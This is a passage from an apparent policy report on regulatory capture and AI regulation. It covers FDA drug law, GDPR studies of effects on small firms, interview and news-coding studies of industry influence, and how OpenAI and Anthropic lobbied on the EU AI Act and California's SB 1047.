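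Sam Peltzman studied the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs before the law, and about 16 a year after it. He used earlier sales to predict how many would have appeared without the law and attributed most of the drop to regulation. He also looked for signs that the law had saved people from useless drugs, for example by checking whether doctors before the law had abandoned new drugs as they gained experience with them, and found few. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have.

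The number of new drugs did fall, but critics have disputed why it fell and how much harm it did. The decline had started before 1962. Other countries also had fewer new drugs, possibly because researchers had used up the easier discoveries and because thalidomide had made everyone more careful. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation had an effect, but a smaller one than the American figures alone would imply.

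Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is probably weaker than his estimate of the costs. Many illnesses get better on their own, so doctors and patients often can't tell whether a drug works, and continued sales are poor evidence that it does. The 1962 law also made the FDA review the drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these may have been minor products, but the number is hard to reconcile with the view that the law had little to fix.

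Thomas returned to the subject in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), comparing the effects of FDA regulation on companies of different sizes. Regulation greatly reduced research productivity at smaller firms but only slightly at the largest. The largest firms also sold more because they faced less competition, which more than made up for their losses. This closely matches the theory of raising rivals' costs, although the large firms had not designed the requirement that helped them.

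Daniel Carpenter showed formally in *Protection without Capture* (2004) how such an advantage can arise without capture. Suppose a regulator cares only about its reputation with the public and learns about companies over time. It will trust a firm that has submitted twenty good applications more than one it has never heard of, so the established firm will get faster approvals even though nobody has influenced the regulator. An AI agency that knew OpenAI's engineers and testing methods well could favour OpenAI in the same way.

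The drug industry's role became more direct in 1992. By then companies and patients were complaining that the FDA took too long to review applications, often about two years. Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA committed to deadlines. The arrangement expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry. Fees now cover around two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs, though a small company usually pays no fee for its first application.

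Approvals became much faster, which benefited patients as well as companies. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with a worst-case loss of 56,000 years from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published a correction but kept their main conclusion. Barker notes that the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, had already criticised the FDA in 2007 for paying too much attention to speed and too little to safety.

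These criticisms are about bias at the margins. Few people think the FDA approves whatever drug companies want. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency's drug regulation, Carpenter attributes the FDA's independence largely to its reputation. Doctors, scientists, legislators and patients came to see the agency as competent and protective, and thalidomide greatly strengthened that view. A company that fought the FDA in public risked looking careless about safety, and it would need the same officials to approve its next drug. The officials also had reason to be careful, because approving a dangerous drug would damage the reputation their power depended on.

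The FDA also shaped the language of the field. It helped establish the three phases of drug trials and the standards for deciding whether a drug works, and companies organised their research around them. In frontier AI, much of the early language came from the labs instead.

A regulator's reputation in one area does not automatically carry over to another. When the FDA's commissioner testified about the tobacco bill in 2007, he warned that the agency had no expertise in ordinary tobacco products and would have to build a programme from nothing. The six decisions it had made by June 2013 suggest that he was right. Drug companies had feared the FDA for decades, but its tobacco centre did not yet have the people or experience that made its drug reviewers formidable.

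### Who wanted the rules and who gained

The four rules differ in who supported them and in what they did:

| Rule | Main supporters | Smaller and newer firms | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | Reformers in Congress, after thalidomide | Much less productive research | Better evidence, fewer new drugs |
| 1992 drug fees | The FDA, drug companies and Congress | Usually no fee for a first application | Faster access, some evidence of worse safety |
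| Basel II | Bank supervisors and large banks | Lost business to large banks in Germany | Banks less able to absorb losses |
| 2009 tobacco law | Health groups and Philip Morris | Long waits for new products, no clear effect on cigarette shares | New powers, some of them long delayed |

Industry support is a poor guide to whether a rule was bad. Industry backed the drug fees, which probably did more good than harm. The market leader backed the 2009 tobacco law, which still gave the FDA new powers. The best evidence of harm to small firms comes from the 1962 law, which the industry had not proposed.

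None of the cases shows what would have happened without the industry's involvement. Barker thought a tobacco law was implausible without Philip Morris's support, and if so, the alternative to a flawed law in 2009 was no law. Glantz and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that health groups had negotiated the terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election made a stronger law possible. Similarly, a compromise on AI that seemed the best available in 2023 may be weaker than what a legislature would accept a few years later.

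The regulator's ability to check a company's evidence may matter more than who proposed the rule. The FDA set demanding standards for drug trials and employed people who could find flaws in the results. Bank supervisors approved banks' models but then largely relied on the models' estimates. Three industries that differ in so many other ways are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Approval for frontier models

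*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives four main reasons to doubt that a simple copy of the drug system would work for AI, although the history of drug regulation makes the idea sound attractive. The licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023 would come close to an FDA for AI if they depended on the results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

The first is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, and it stays the same after approval. A lab may update a model every few weeks, and users can connect it to new tools or train it further. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product. If every change does, labs will constantly be waiting for approval, but if very few do, the model people use may soon have little in common with the one that was approved.

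Uncertainty about the harms is a deeper problem. Researchers can estimate how often a drug causes a side effect because a trial has enough patients to count, but nobody can calculate the probability that a new model will help someone cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Evaluators can show that a model has the knowledge to carry out part of an attack, but estimating the probability of disaster from that is largely a matter of judgement. Companies have the most room to influence a regulator on such questions.

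Harm from AI can also spread well beyond the user. A bad drug mainly injures those who take it, and a regulator can stop its sale. But a model that helps one person break into computer networks can harm people who have never used it, and copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation after the developer withdraws it. These differences strengthen the argument for acting before release, but they also mean that experiments on consenting users would miss much of the danger.

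Finally, responsibility for an AI product is spread over many companies. One may train a model, another adapt it for hospitals and a third build it into a product. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, usually controls the whole process and can answer for the result. If an AI law licensed only the original developer, it would miss risks that other companies add later. Licensing everyone in the chain would cover thousands of small firms, which is close to what critics of licensing fear.

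Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect governments to learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests, which might solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that draws on their paper, is more favourable and argues for seriously considering an approval system, but it recommends several steps before requiring approval for frontier models. It notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have specific medical purposes, so the FDA could assess each one against a defined task, which is much harder with a general-purpose model.

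Carpenter's history suggests that the FDA's drug reviewers could refuse a powerful company because they had decades of experience and strong public support. A new AI agency would have the power to refuse licences from its first day, but might lack the confidence to refuse a lab that knew far more about the model. It could also become slow and cautious for fear of an early mistake, as the tobacco centre was with new products, and then companies with models already on the market would benefit most.

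## Statistical studies of compliance costs and smaller firms

If costly rules protect large firms, markets should become more concentrated after one takes effect. Economists have tested this repeatedly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which began to apply on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must let people see, correct or delete it. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that target people in it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

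These studies show how a costly rule affects smaller firms, regardless of who wanted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that legislators drafted the GDPR to protect individual rights. Yet its measured costs fall hardest on small firms, much as those of the 1962 drug law did.

### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside companies, called vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors or play videos, and many vendors receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on 27,303 popular websites once just before the deadline and 13 times over the next six months, using a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

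Sites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the index Mirza used for cigarettes, but on a scale where 10,000 is a monopoly. Concentration rose by 17% overall, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6% when Google and Facebook were excluded, so the law favoured Google and Facebook more than large vendors in general.

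By the end of 2018 the number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their old levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The reason the effect faded is hard to determine, because vendor use had been growing for years and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, as sites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. They therefore trust the one-week figures most. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they could relax their compliance. Stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

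Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, did use a control group and reached a different conclusion about concentration. They followed 294 websites for 32 months and compared EU sites with others. The number of trackers (software that collects data about visitors) rose in both groups, but EU sites had about four fewer per site, or 15% fewer, than expected from the comparison. Providers with large market shares supplied about half of all trackers but accounted for about 60% of the reduction, the opposite of what would be expected under the entry-barrier argument.

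The two studies' results may differ because Johnson's scans never clicked on a consent notice, while the tracker data came from real people's browsers. The tracker estimate also depends heavily on the comparison. EU sites started with 16.6 trackers on average and the others with 9.3, and the calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have added the same number. In a broader sample of 29,735 sites, the reduction was only about one tracker per site.

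The clearest evidence that the GDPR hurt small sites more than large ones comes from visitor numbers. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, studied 6,387 websites in 13 countries, from 11 months before the compliance deadline to 19 months after it. They used visits by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU as a comparison group. Weekly visits to the average affected site were down by 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21% of their visits, while the largest tenth lost 9%.

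That effect grew over time, while regulators were starting to take enforcement action. But about a quarter of sites gained visits. The pattern fits better with small sites losing the targeted advertising that brought them new users, and with people becoming warier of sharing data, than with compliance costs.

Results also vary by market. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration in European social media between 2015 and 2020 and affected large companies more than smaller ones. This counts against Dickinson's broad claim that laws written for a new technology entrench existing firms.

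### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the losses included apps that many people would have installed. Using a model of how people choose apps, the paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from the store.

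Janßen and colleagues looked for a part of the world unaffected by the GDPR and could not find one. Over the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but the figure was between 38% and 50% in each of six distant countries, including India and Japan. The researchers take this as a sign that the GDPR's effects reached everywhere, but the same pattern would also be expected if something other than the GDPR had removed the apps.

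A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that the number of apps in Google's store fell because Google removed outdated ones. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it cleared outdated apps out of its store for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, about two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total in its store fell far less.

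This explanation is convincing for the exits. Janßen and colleagues point out that 30% of apps requesting sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 16% of other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either cause could have produced the difference.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because it happened in both stores. Google's and Apple's stores each gained roughly 200,000 apps a quarter until mid-2017 and about half as many by late 2018. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. But the decline began before the law applied, so developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing anyway.

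Even if the GDPR caused every app exit, the immediate effect on market shares was small, because the apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. Any lasting advantage for established developers would have come from potential competitors not entering the market.

### Profits and production costs

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, came closer to measuring compliance costs directly. They used the accounts of 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU from 2011 to 2020 to compare industries that sold a lot to European consumers with those that sold little. Profits at the more exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% while sales held steady, which suggests that the firms were paying to comply rather than losing customers. The burden fell mostly on smaller companies, and the effect tapered off after a year.

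Frey and Presidente do not insist that the link is causal, and their data contain too few small firms. Their estimates have also changed. The version from two years earlier, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8% fall in profits across all firms and nearly double that for small technology companies. The samples differ, but the earlier paper gives a very different impression of what the law cost.

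The GDPR's cost to most firms was probably modest. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the regulation made data 20% more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.5%, because data is a small part of firms' spending.

Reviews of this research are more negative than its individual results. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that modest gains in privacy came with fewer start-ups, less innovation and more concentrated markets. A literature survey by Johnson (2024), who led the vendor study, also finds that the law sped up exits and slowed entry. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), says such findings can be trusted only if the policy has reached its full effect, the comparison is valid and the assessors are independent.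 CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has a stake in the answer, but the first two conditions are sensible. The vendor and app studies lack a valid comparison, and most of the data end within two years of the deadline.

The studies provide fairly good evidence that smaller firms fared worse under the GDPR, but mixed evidence of a lasting increase in market concentration. They also measure costs much better than benefits, because company accounts don't show gains in privacy and wouldn't show a disaster that an AI safety test prevented.

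### What compliance might cost an AI developer

The importance of a fixed cost depends on how much a developer spends on everything else. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- **Cost of compliance.** The low and high figures are $1.7 million and $70 million a year. They come from survey evidence on the GDPR, reported in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*, which gives the first as typical for small and medium-sized firms and the second for large ones. The middle figure, $10 million, is close to the €10 million a year that Frey and Presidente say some companies exceeded. Treating the survey figures as yearly costs is a further assumption.
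- **Spending.** A frontier lab spends $1 billion a year on developing models, a challenger $100 million and a start-up $10 million. The first figure fits Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, who put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The other two are illustrative.
- **Exemption.** Developers that spend less than $100 million a year pay nothing.

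None of these is an estimate for an actual AI law, such as the EU's AI Act or SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. A duty to publish documents would probably cost less than a duty to commission outside audits.

| Assumed yearly cost | Frontier lab | Challenger | Start-up, no exemption | Start-up, exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7m for everyone | 0.17% | 1.7% | 17% | 0% |
| $10m for everyone | 1% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
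| $70m for everyone | 7% | 70% | 700% | 0% |
| $70m for the lab, $1.7m for the others | 7% | 1.7% | 17% | 0% |

Without an exemption, even the cheapest rule costs the start-up a sixth of its budget. The exemption solves that problem completely but does nothing for the challenger, the firm most likely to threaten the leaders. One reply is that anybody able to train such a model can afford to test it. That is true at a cost of $1.7 million, but at $10 million the challenger has a reason to complain, and at $70 million it would probably give up.

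The last row shows that the comparison depends heavily on whether the cost is fixed. Large firms in the GDPR survey paid about 41 times as much as small ones. If AI rules worked the same way, compliance would take a larger share of the lab's spending than of the challenger's. Some duties, such as monitoring customers or securing buildings, would cost more as the company grew, unlike dangerous-capability evaluations.

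The table probably understates the lab's advantage, because a challenger might have to build a testing team from scratch, while the lab already has one. It also omits the cost of delay.

### Conditions under which the privacy results would transfer

The GDPR applied to almost every firm that handled Europeans' personal data, even a single developer with a free app. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. A rule that covers just those companies imposes no compliance costs on thousands of small firms, so it cannot drive them out that way. The GDPR also restricted an input that small websites needed to find customers, while a testing requirement leaves a small AI developer free to use the same data and computers as before.

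This difference could shrink if a threshold stayed fixed while training grew cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run at the July paper's example threshold, which would have cost nearly $100 million in 2023, will cost about $12.5 million in 2029. Spending $10 million on compliance would then add 80% to the cost of the run. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how critics raised this problem with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that relied on the same threshold. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computing cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill, but such a condition would keep a developer exempt if its run cost $12.5 million.

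The GDPR results would also become more relevant if a law extended duties to firms that adapt someone else's model. A company that trains an existing model further to read medical scans might then need its own risk assessment and audit. There could be thousands of such companies, and many would resemble the small firms in the GDPR studies much more than OpenAI.

Customers could produce a similar effect even if the law exempted every small developer. The websites that dropped Google's competitors were customers choosing suppliers, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have seemed to offer a better product or less legal risk. If a hospital or bank could be liable for the AI model it uses, its lawyers might prefer a model that a regulator had already examined to one from an exempt start-up.

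## Interviews with policy experts and coded news reports

Two studies have looked directly at how companies influence the people who write AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and Birhane and colleagues coded news articles for signs of capture. Company accounts and app stores can show how a costly rule affects small firms, but they can't show this influence.

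### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the RAND Corporation, held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. He did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees were anonymous, which probably made them franker but prevents readers from checking who said what.

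Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy going against the public interest because industry influenced policymakers. A bad policy that companies had nothing to do with isn't capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good one. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's standard, this definition doesn't explicitly require that the industry intended the result.

Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies influence policy, and asked what was missing and which mattered most in AI. The final version has 15 channels. The interviewees named these most often:

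| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems, measures and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who may then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts or share them selectively |
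| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists or what their outlets publish |

Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important. The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much effect it had, and the prepared table may have prompted some answers. Wei also added examples and mechanisms to the table as the interviews went on, so counts for different channels are only roughly comparable.

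The most useful finding for the capture objection is that most interviewees feared industry would get weak rules or none. They described exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer, and attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet built businesses that needed protecting. The second said that using regulation to keep newcomers out made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

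The remark about unprotected businesses is out of date because the leading labs now have large revenues to defend. The remark about training costs is less dated, but it applies only to competitors that train frontier models from scratch.

This is moderate evidence against the entry-barrier form of the objection. The questions in Wei and colleagues' appendix did not mention entry barriers, but one was an open-ended question about what goals companies pursue when they try to shape AI policy, so anyone who thought the labs wanted to shut out rivals could have said so. But the people most likely to say so were not interviewed. The study excluded staff of companies such as Meta and Mistral, which publish models openly, and the list of interviewees includes no start-up founders or investors. Those groups had made the accusation most loudly in 2023. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations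 were sincere, because they served the accusers' own interests.

Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many were concerned about how much influence industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against citing their work as proof of capture. Capture is hard to establish partly because their definition requires knowing what the public interest is, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

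The former congressional staffer combined the two forms of the objection, much as Marcus had at the May 2023 hearing. The staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them further spending and force competitors to match them. If a lab already spends $100 million a year on testing and a smaller rival spends $20 million, a law requiring $100 million would cost the lab nothing extra and the rival another $80 million a year.

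The interviews also covered how a company's practice might become law. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the voluntary commitments made at the White House as examples of agenda-setting. A think-tank executive worried that such announcements "essentially" set "the agenda for regulation". Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. By their definition, agenda-setting would count as capture only if a government copied the company's policy and the public was worse off than it would otherwise have been.

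### Where a jointly written paper would fit

Wei and colleagues do not list papers co-written by lab staff and outsiders among their examples of influence. They cite the July 2023 paper, "Frontier AI Regulation", as an authority, for instance on how much less governments know about AI systems than the companies do. They also thank Markus Anderljung, that paper's lead author, in their acknowledgements for his comments or conversation. This is another sign of how small the field is, though it doesn't discredit the study.

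Some of the interviewees' remarks still apply to such papers. The former congressional staffer said companies can support people who already share their views, without paying anyone to change their mind. An outside academic who sincerely favours testing requirements could help a lab in this way without ever receiving money from it. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and learning that a large share had.

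The staffer also thought that companies prefer to argue about technical details because officials are then arguing on the companies' terms, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. The 2023 papers discuss thresholds, tests and levels of access, which are the details labs know most about. But a government can't write a testing rule without those details. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of industry.

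All of this describes early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the interviewees had little to say about enforcement. Several expected more staff to move between government and industry once there were rules to interpret, and one predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first ones. The study can't show whether either prediction came true.

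### A hundred news articles

For Birhane and colleagues, seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research on capture and drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- **Direct influence on policy** (four mechanisms), such as lobbying and political contributions.
- **Conflicting involvement** (three), such as officials who own a stake in a company they oversee.
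- **Market influence** (four), such as using a dominant position to dictate standards.
- **Elusion of law** (six), from contentious readings of a statute to bribery.
- **Epistemic and discourse influence** (ten), such as hyping a technology, playing down its risks, or "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without meaningful action.

They then looked for the mechanisms in 100 articles. Twenty-five came at random from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the team had deliberately built that pool from articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from the news agency Reuters. Google News searches for AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain had produced 24,629 results for three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. The periods covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations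 on the EU's AI Act. The team kept only Reuters stories with certain words in the title, such as "OpenAI", "Google", "antitrust" or "rule", chose 181 that looked relevant, and sampled 75 of them. "Anthropic" was not among the title words, so a story about that company qualified only if its headline contained another word on the list. (Birhane and colleagues' summary for general readers says all 100 articles came from around these events, but the paper says so only of the 75.)

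Two people coded each article separately. Before comparing notes, they agreed on every mechanism for 21 articles, on at least one for another 44, and on none for the remaining 35. Low agreement is not surprising with 27 overlapping labels and no limit on how many a coder could use. For example, one coder read a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic pressure on the German government, and the other did not. The pairs then discussed every difference and dropped mechanisms they could not agree on. The final labels are probably better than the initial ones, but another team using the same taxonomy might well reach a different total.

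That total was 249 instances of capture mechanisms:

| | 25 articles from the shared pool | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with none | 0 | 11 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
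| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

Influence on discourse was the most frequent category, appearing in 55 articles. Elusion of law came next. In most of these cases, companies disregarded existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreted them contentiously. The coders also found arguments used to justify capture in 49 articles. The most common were about regulation stifling innovation (16% of all articles), red tape (15%), national interest, and competitiveness (12%).

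The two groups of articles differ so much that the combined figures depend on how many articles the team took from each. Lobbying appeared in 12 of the 100 articles. If the team had taken 75 from the shared pool and 25 from Reuters, with the same percentages in each group, it would have appeared in about 31. The 249 instances are therefore a count of what these coders found in these articles, and do not show how often companies capture policy or even how often the press reports it.

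Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure the extent or effects of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They may be right, but the evidence for that has to come from the investigations they cite rather than from their count from coded news reports.

### What each study could detect

The two studies use "capture" to mean different things. Suppose a lab's chief executive meets a minister and argues against a bill, and the bill passes unchanged. Birhane and colleagues could code a news report of the meeting as an instance of a capture mechanism. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would not be capture, because the policy did not change. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the finding that 89 of 100 articles contained a capture mechanism and the finding that most of the experts interviewed did not think American policy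 was captured.

Interviews and news reports also reveal different things. Thirteen of 17 interviewees named advocacy, but lobbying appeared in only two of the 75 Reuters stories. Private meetings rarely make news, but lawsuits and fines do, and this probably helps explain why law-breaking was so prominent in the articles yet has no channel of its own in Wei's table. Reading transcripts avoids an editor's choice of what to report, though transcripts contain only what people were willing to say in public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines transcripts of the six Senate hearings that began with Altman's testimony in May 2023, looking for industry-dominated ideas of the public interest.

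Both studies found that control of the terms of debate was the most common channel of influence, and that the pressure was mostly for less regulation. Their agreement lends these findings some support because the methods are so different, but it is weaker evidence about the 2023 papers, which asked for more regulation. None of the 27 mechanisms describes a company that supports strict rules because they would burden its rivals, so the coders could not have recorded entry-barrier capture directly even if Reuters had reported it. The coders also searched for large technology companies of all kinds, and a dispute over Meta's privacy practices or Google's market power is little evidence of what lab researchers wanted from a licence.

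### Tracing a paper into a law

Neither study compared a proposal with the text of a law, so neither could show that a jointly written paper changed a law. A study that made this comparison would start with the provisions of the 2023 papers, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations or the duty to admit outside testers. For each provision, researchers would need the paper's earlier drafts to see whether lab employees had added, softened or removed it. They would then look for the provision in successive drafts of laws and orders, and ask the officials who wrote those drafts where it came from. Emails and meeting records would help, because an official may have heard an idea from one of the authors months before the paper came out.

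Software could do some of the searching for signs of influence. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, matched lobby groups' position papers to members' speeches by similarity of meaning, then checked the matches against retweets and publicly disclosed meetings. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to suggest where to look, but a match doesn't prove influence, because a legislator and a lobbyist may simply agree.

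Citations are another lead. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines Overton, a database of the research cited in policy documents. Overton could show which governments' documents cite the July paper. But officials can borrow an idea without citing it, or cite a source they ignore. Tran and colleagues describe research on federal rules in which agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to make their decisions easier to defend in court.

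Even clear evidence that a statute drew on a paper would not show what would have happened without the labs. Researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar proposals written in the same months without lab employees. If, for example, legislators adopted 12 of 40 provisions from joint papers and 6 of 40 from independent ones, that would suggest that lab involvement helped, unless the labs had joined proposals that were already popular. An experiment could avoid this problem when measuring the effect of the labs' status. Researchers could give legislative staff the same proposal with or without lab affiliations on the title page, chosen at random, and ask how strongly they would support it.

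These designs would measure influence, but capture also requires a worse result for the public. Carpenter (2014) observes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of researchers have relied on correlations between policy and other factors, and still find capture hard to demonstrate. In ProMarket, he suggested using statutes as the measure of the public interest and asking whether industry had moved policy away from them. That would work for an agency applying an AI law, but not for the law itself, which the 2023 papers were meant to influence. To study the law, researchers would have to say in advance which version of a provision would have served the public better, for example one with a lower coverage threshold.

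## What the labs did when bills were proposed

The labs' responses to actual bills are better evidence of what they wanted than the 2023 papers, because a bill might have burdened them and the papers did not. A lab seeking to keep out competitors would back expensive duties for everyone, while one seeking weak rules would oppose strict duties and prefer a mild federal law to state laws. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted differently from one another, and some of their actions fit neither pattern.

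### Brussels and Sacramento, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI was lobbying on the EU's AI Act before either of the 2023 papers came out. In a September 2022 white paper, it told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The high-risk label would have required documentation, risk management and human oversight. TIME magazine published the document in June 2023 and reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the law. The version the European Parliament approved that month set separate, lighter requirements for foundation models. OpenAI may not have caused this, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction.

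In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. This resembles corrosive capture, because OpenAI supported regulation in general while resisting it where a binding law was closest. In OpenAI's defence, opposing heavy obligations on GPT-3 was consistent with Altman's view that only much more powerful systems needed a licence.

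California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them for violations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

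Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted them to remove most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred and to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Legislators accepted much of this. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

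Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X in December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 published in full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He recalled concluding early on that Newsom would veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large. He wrote most of the letter proposing amendments himself, tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and thought he had almost succeeded. He also said that an investor had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright. During those weeks he read economic theory to see whether the capture objection was sound, and decided that capture was real in some industries but that critics made little sense when they applied the idea to AI.

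OpenAI's opposition is only modest evidence against the entry-barrier account, because the bill exempted most small firms and so would have left OpenAI carrying much of the cost itself. Still, open-weight developers such as Meta were more worried about the bill than companies that keep their models on their own servers were. Supporting it would have given OpenAI a good opportunity to use the law against open-weight rivals, but OpenAI lobbied against it.

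Anthropic's amendments weakened enforcement, as the corrosive account predicts, but the company then gave cautious support to a bill that its largest competitors opposed. Amodei defends the amendments by arguing that the original bill had no chance of becoming law. He may be right, but the amended bill did not become law either, so the concessions did not achieve their purpose.

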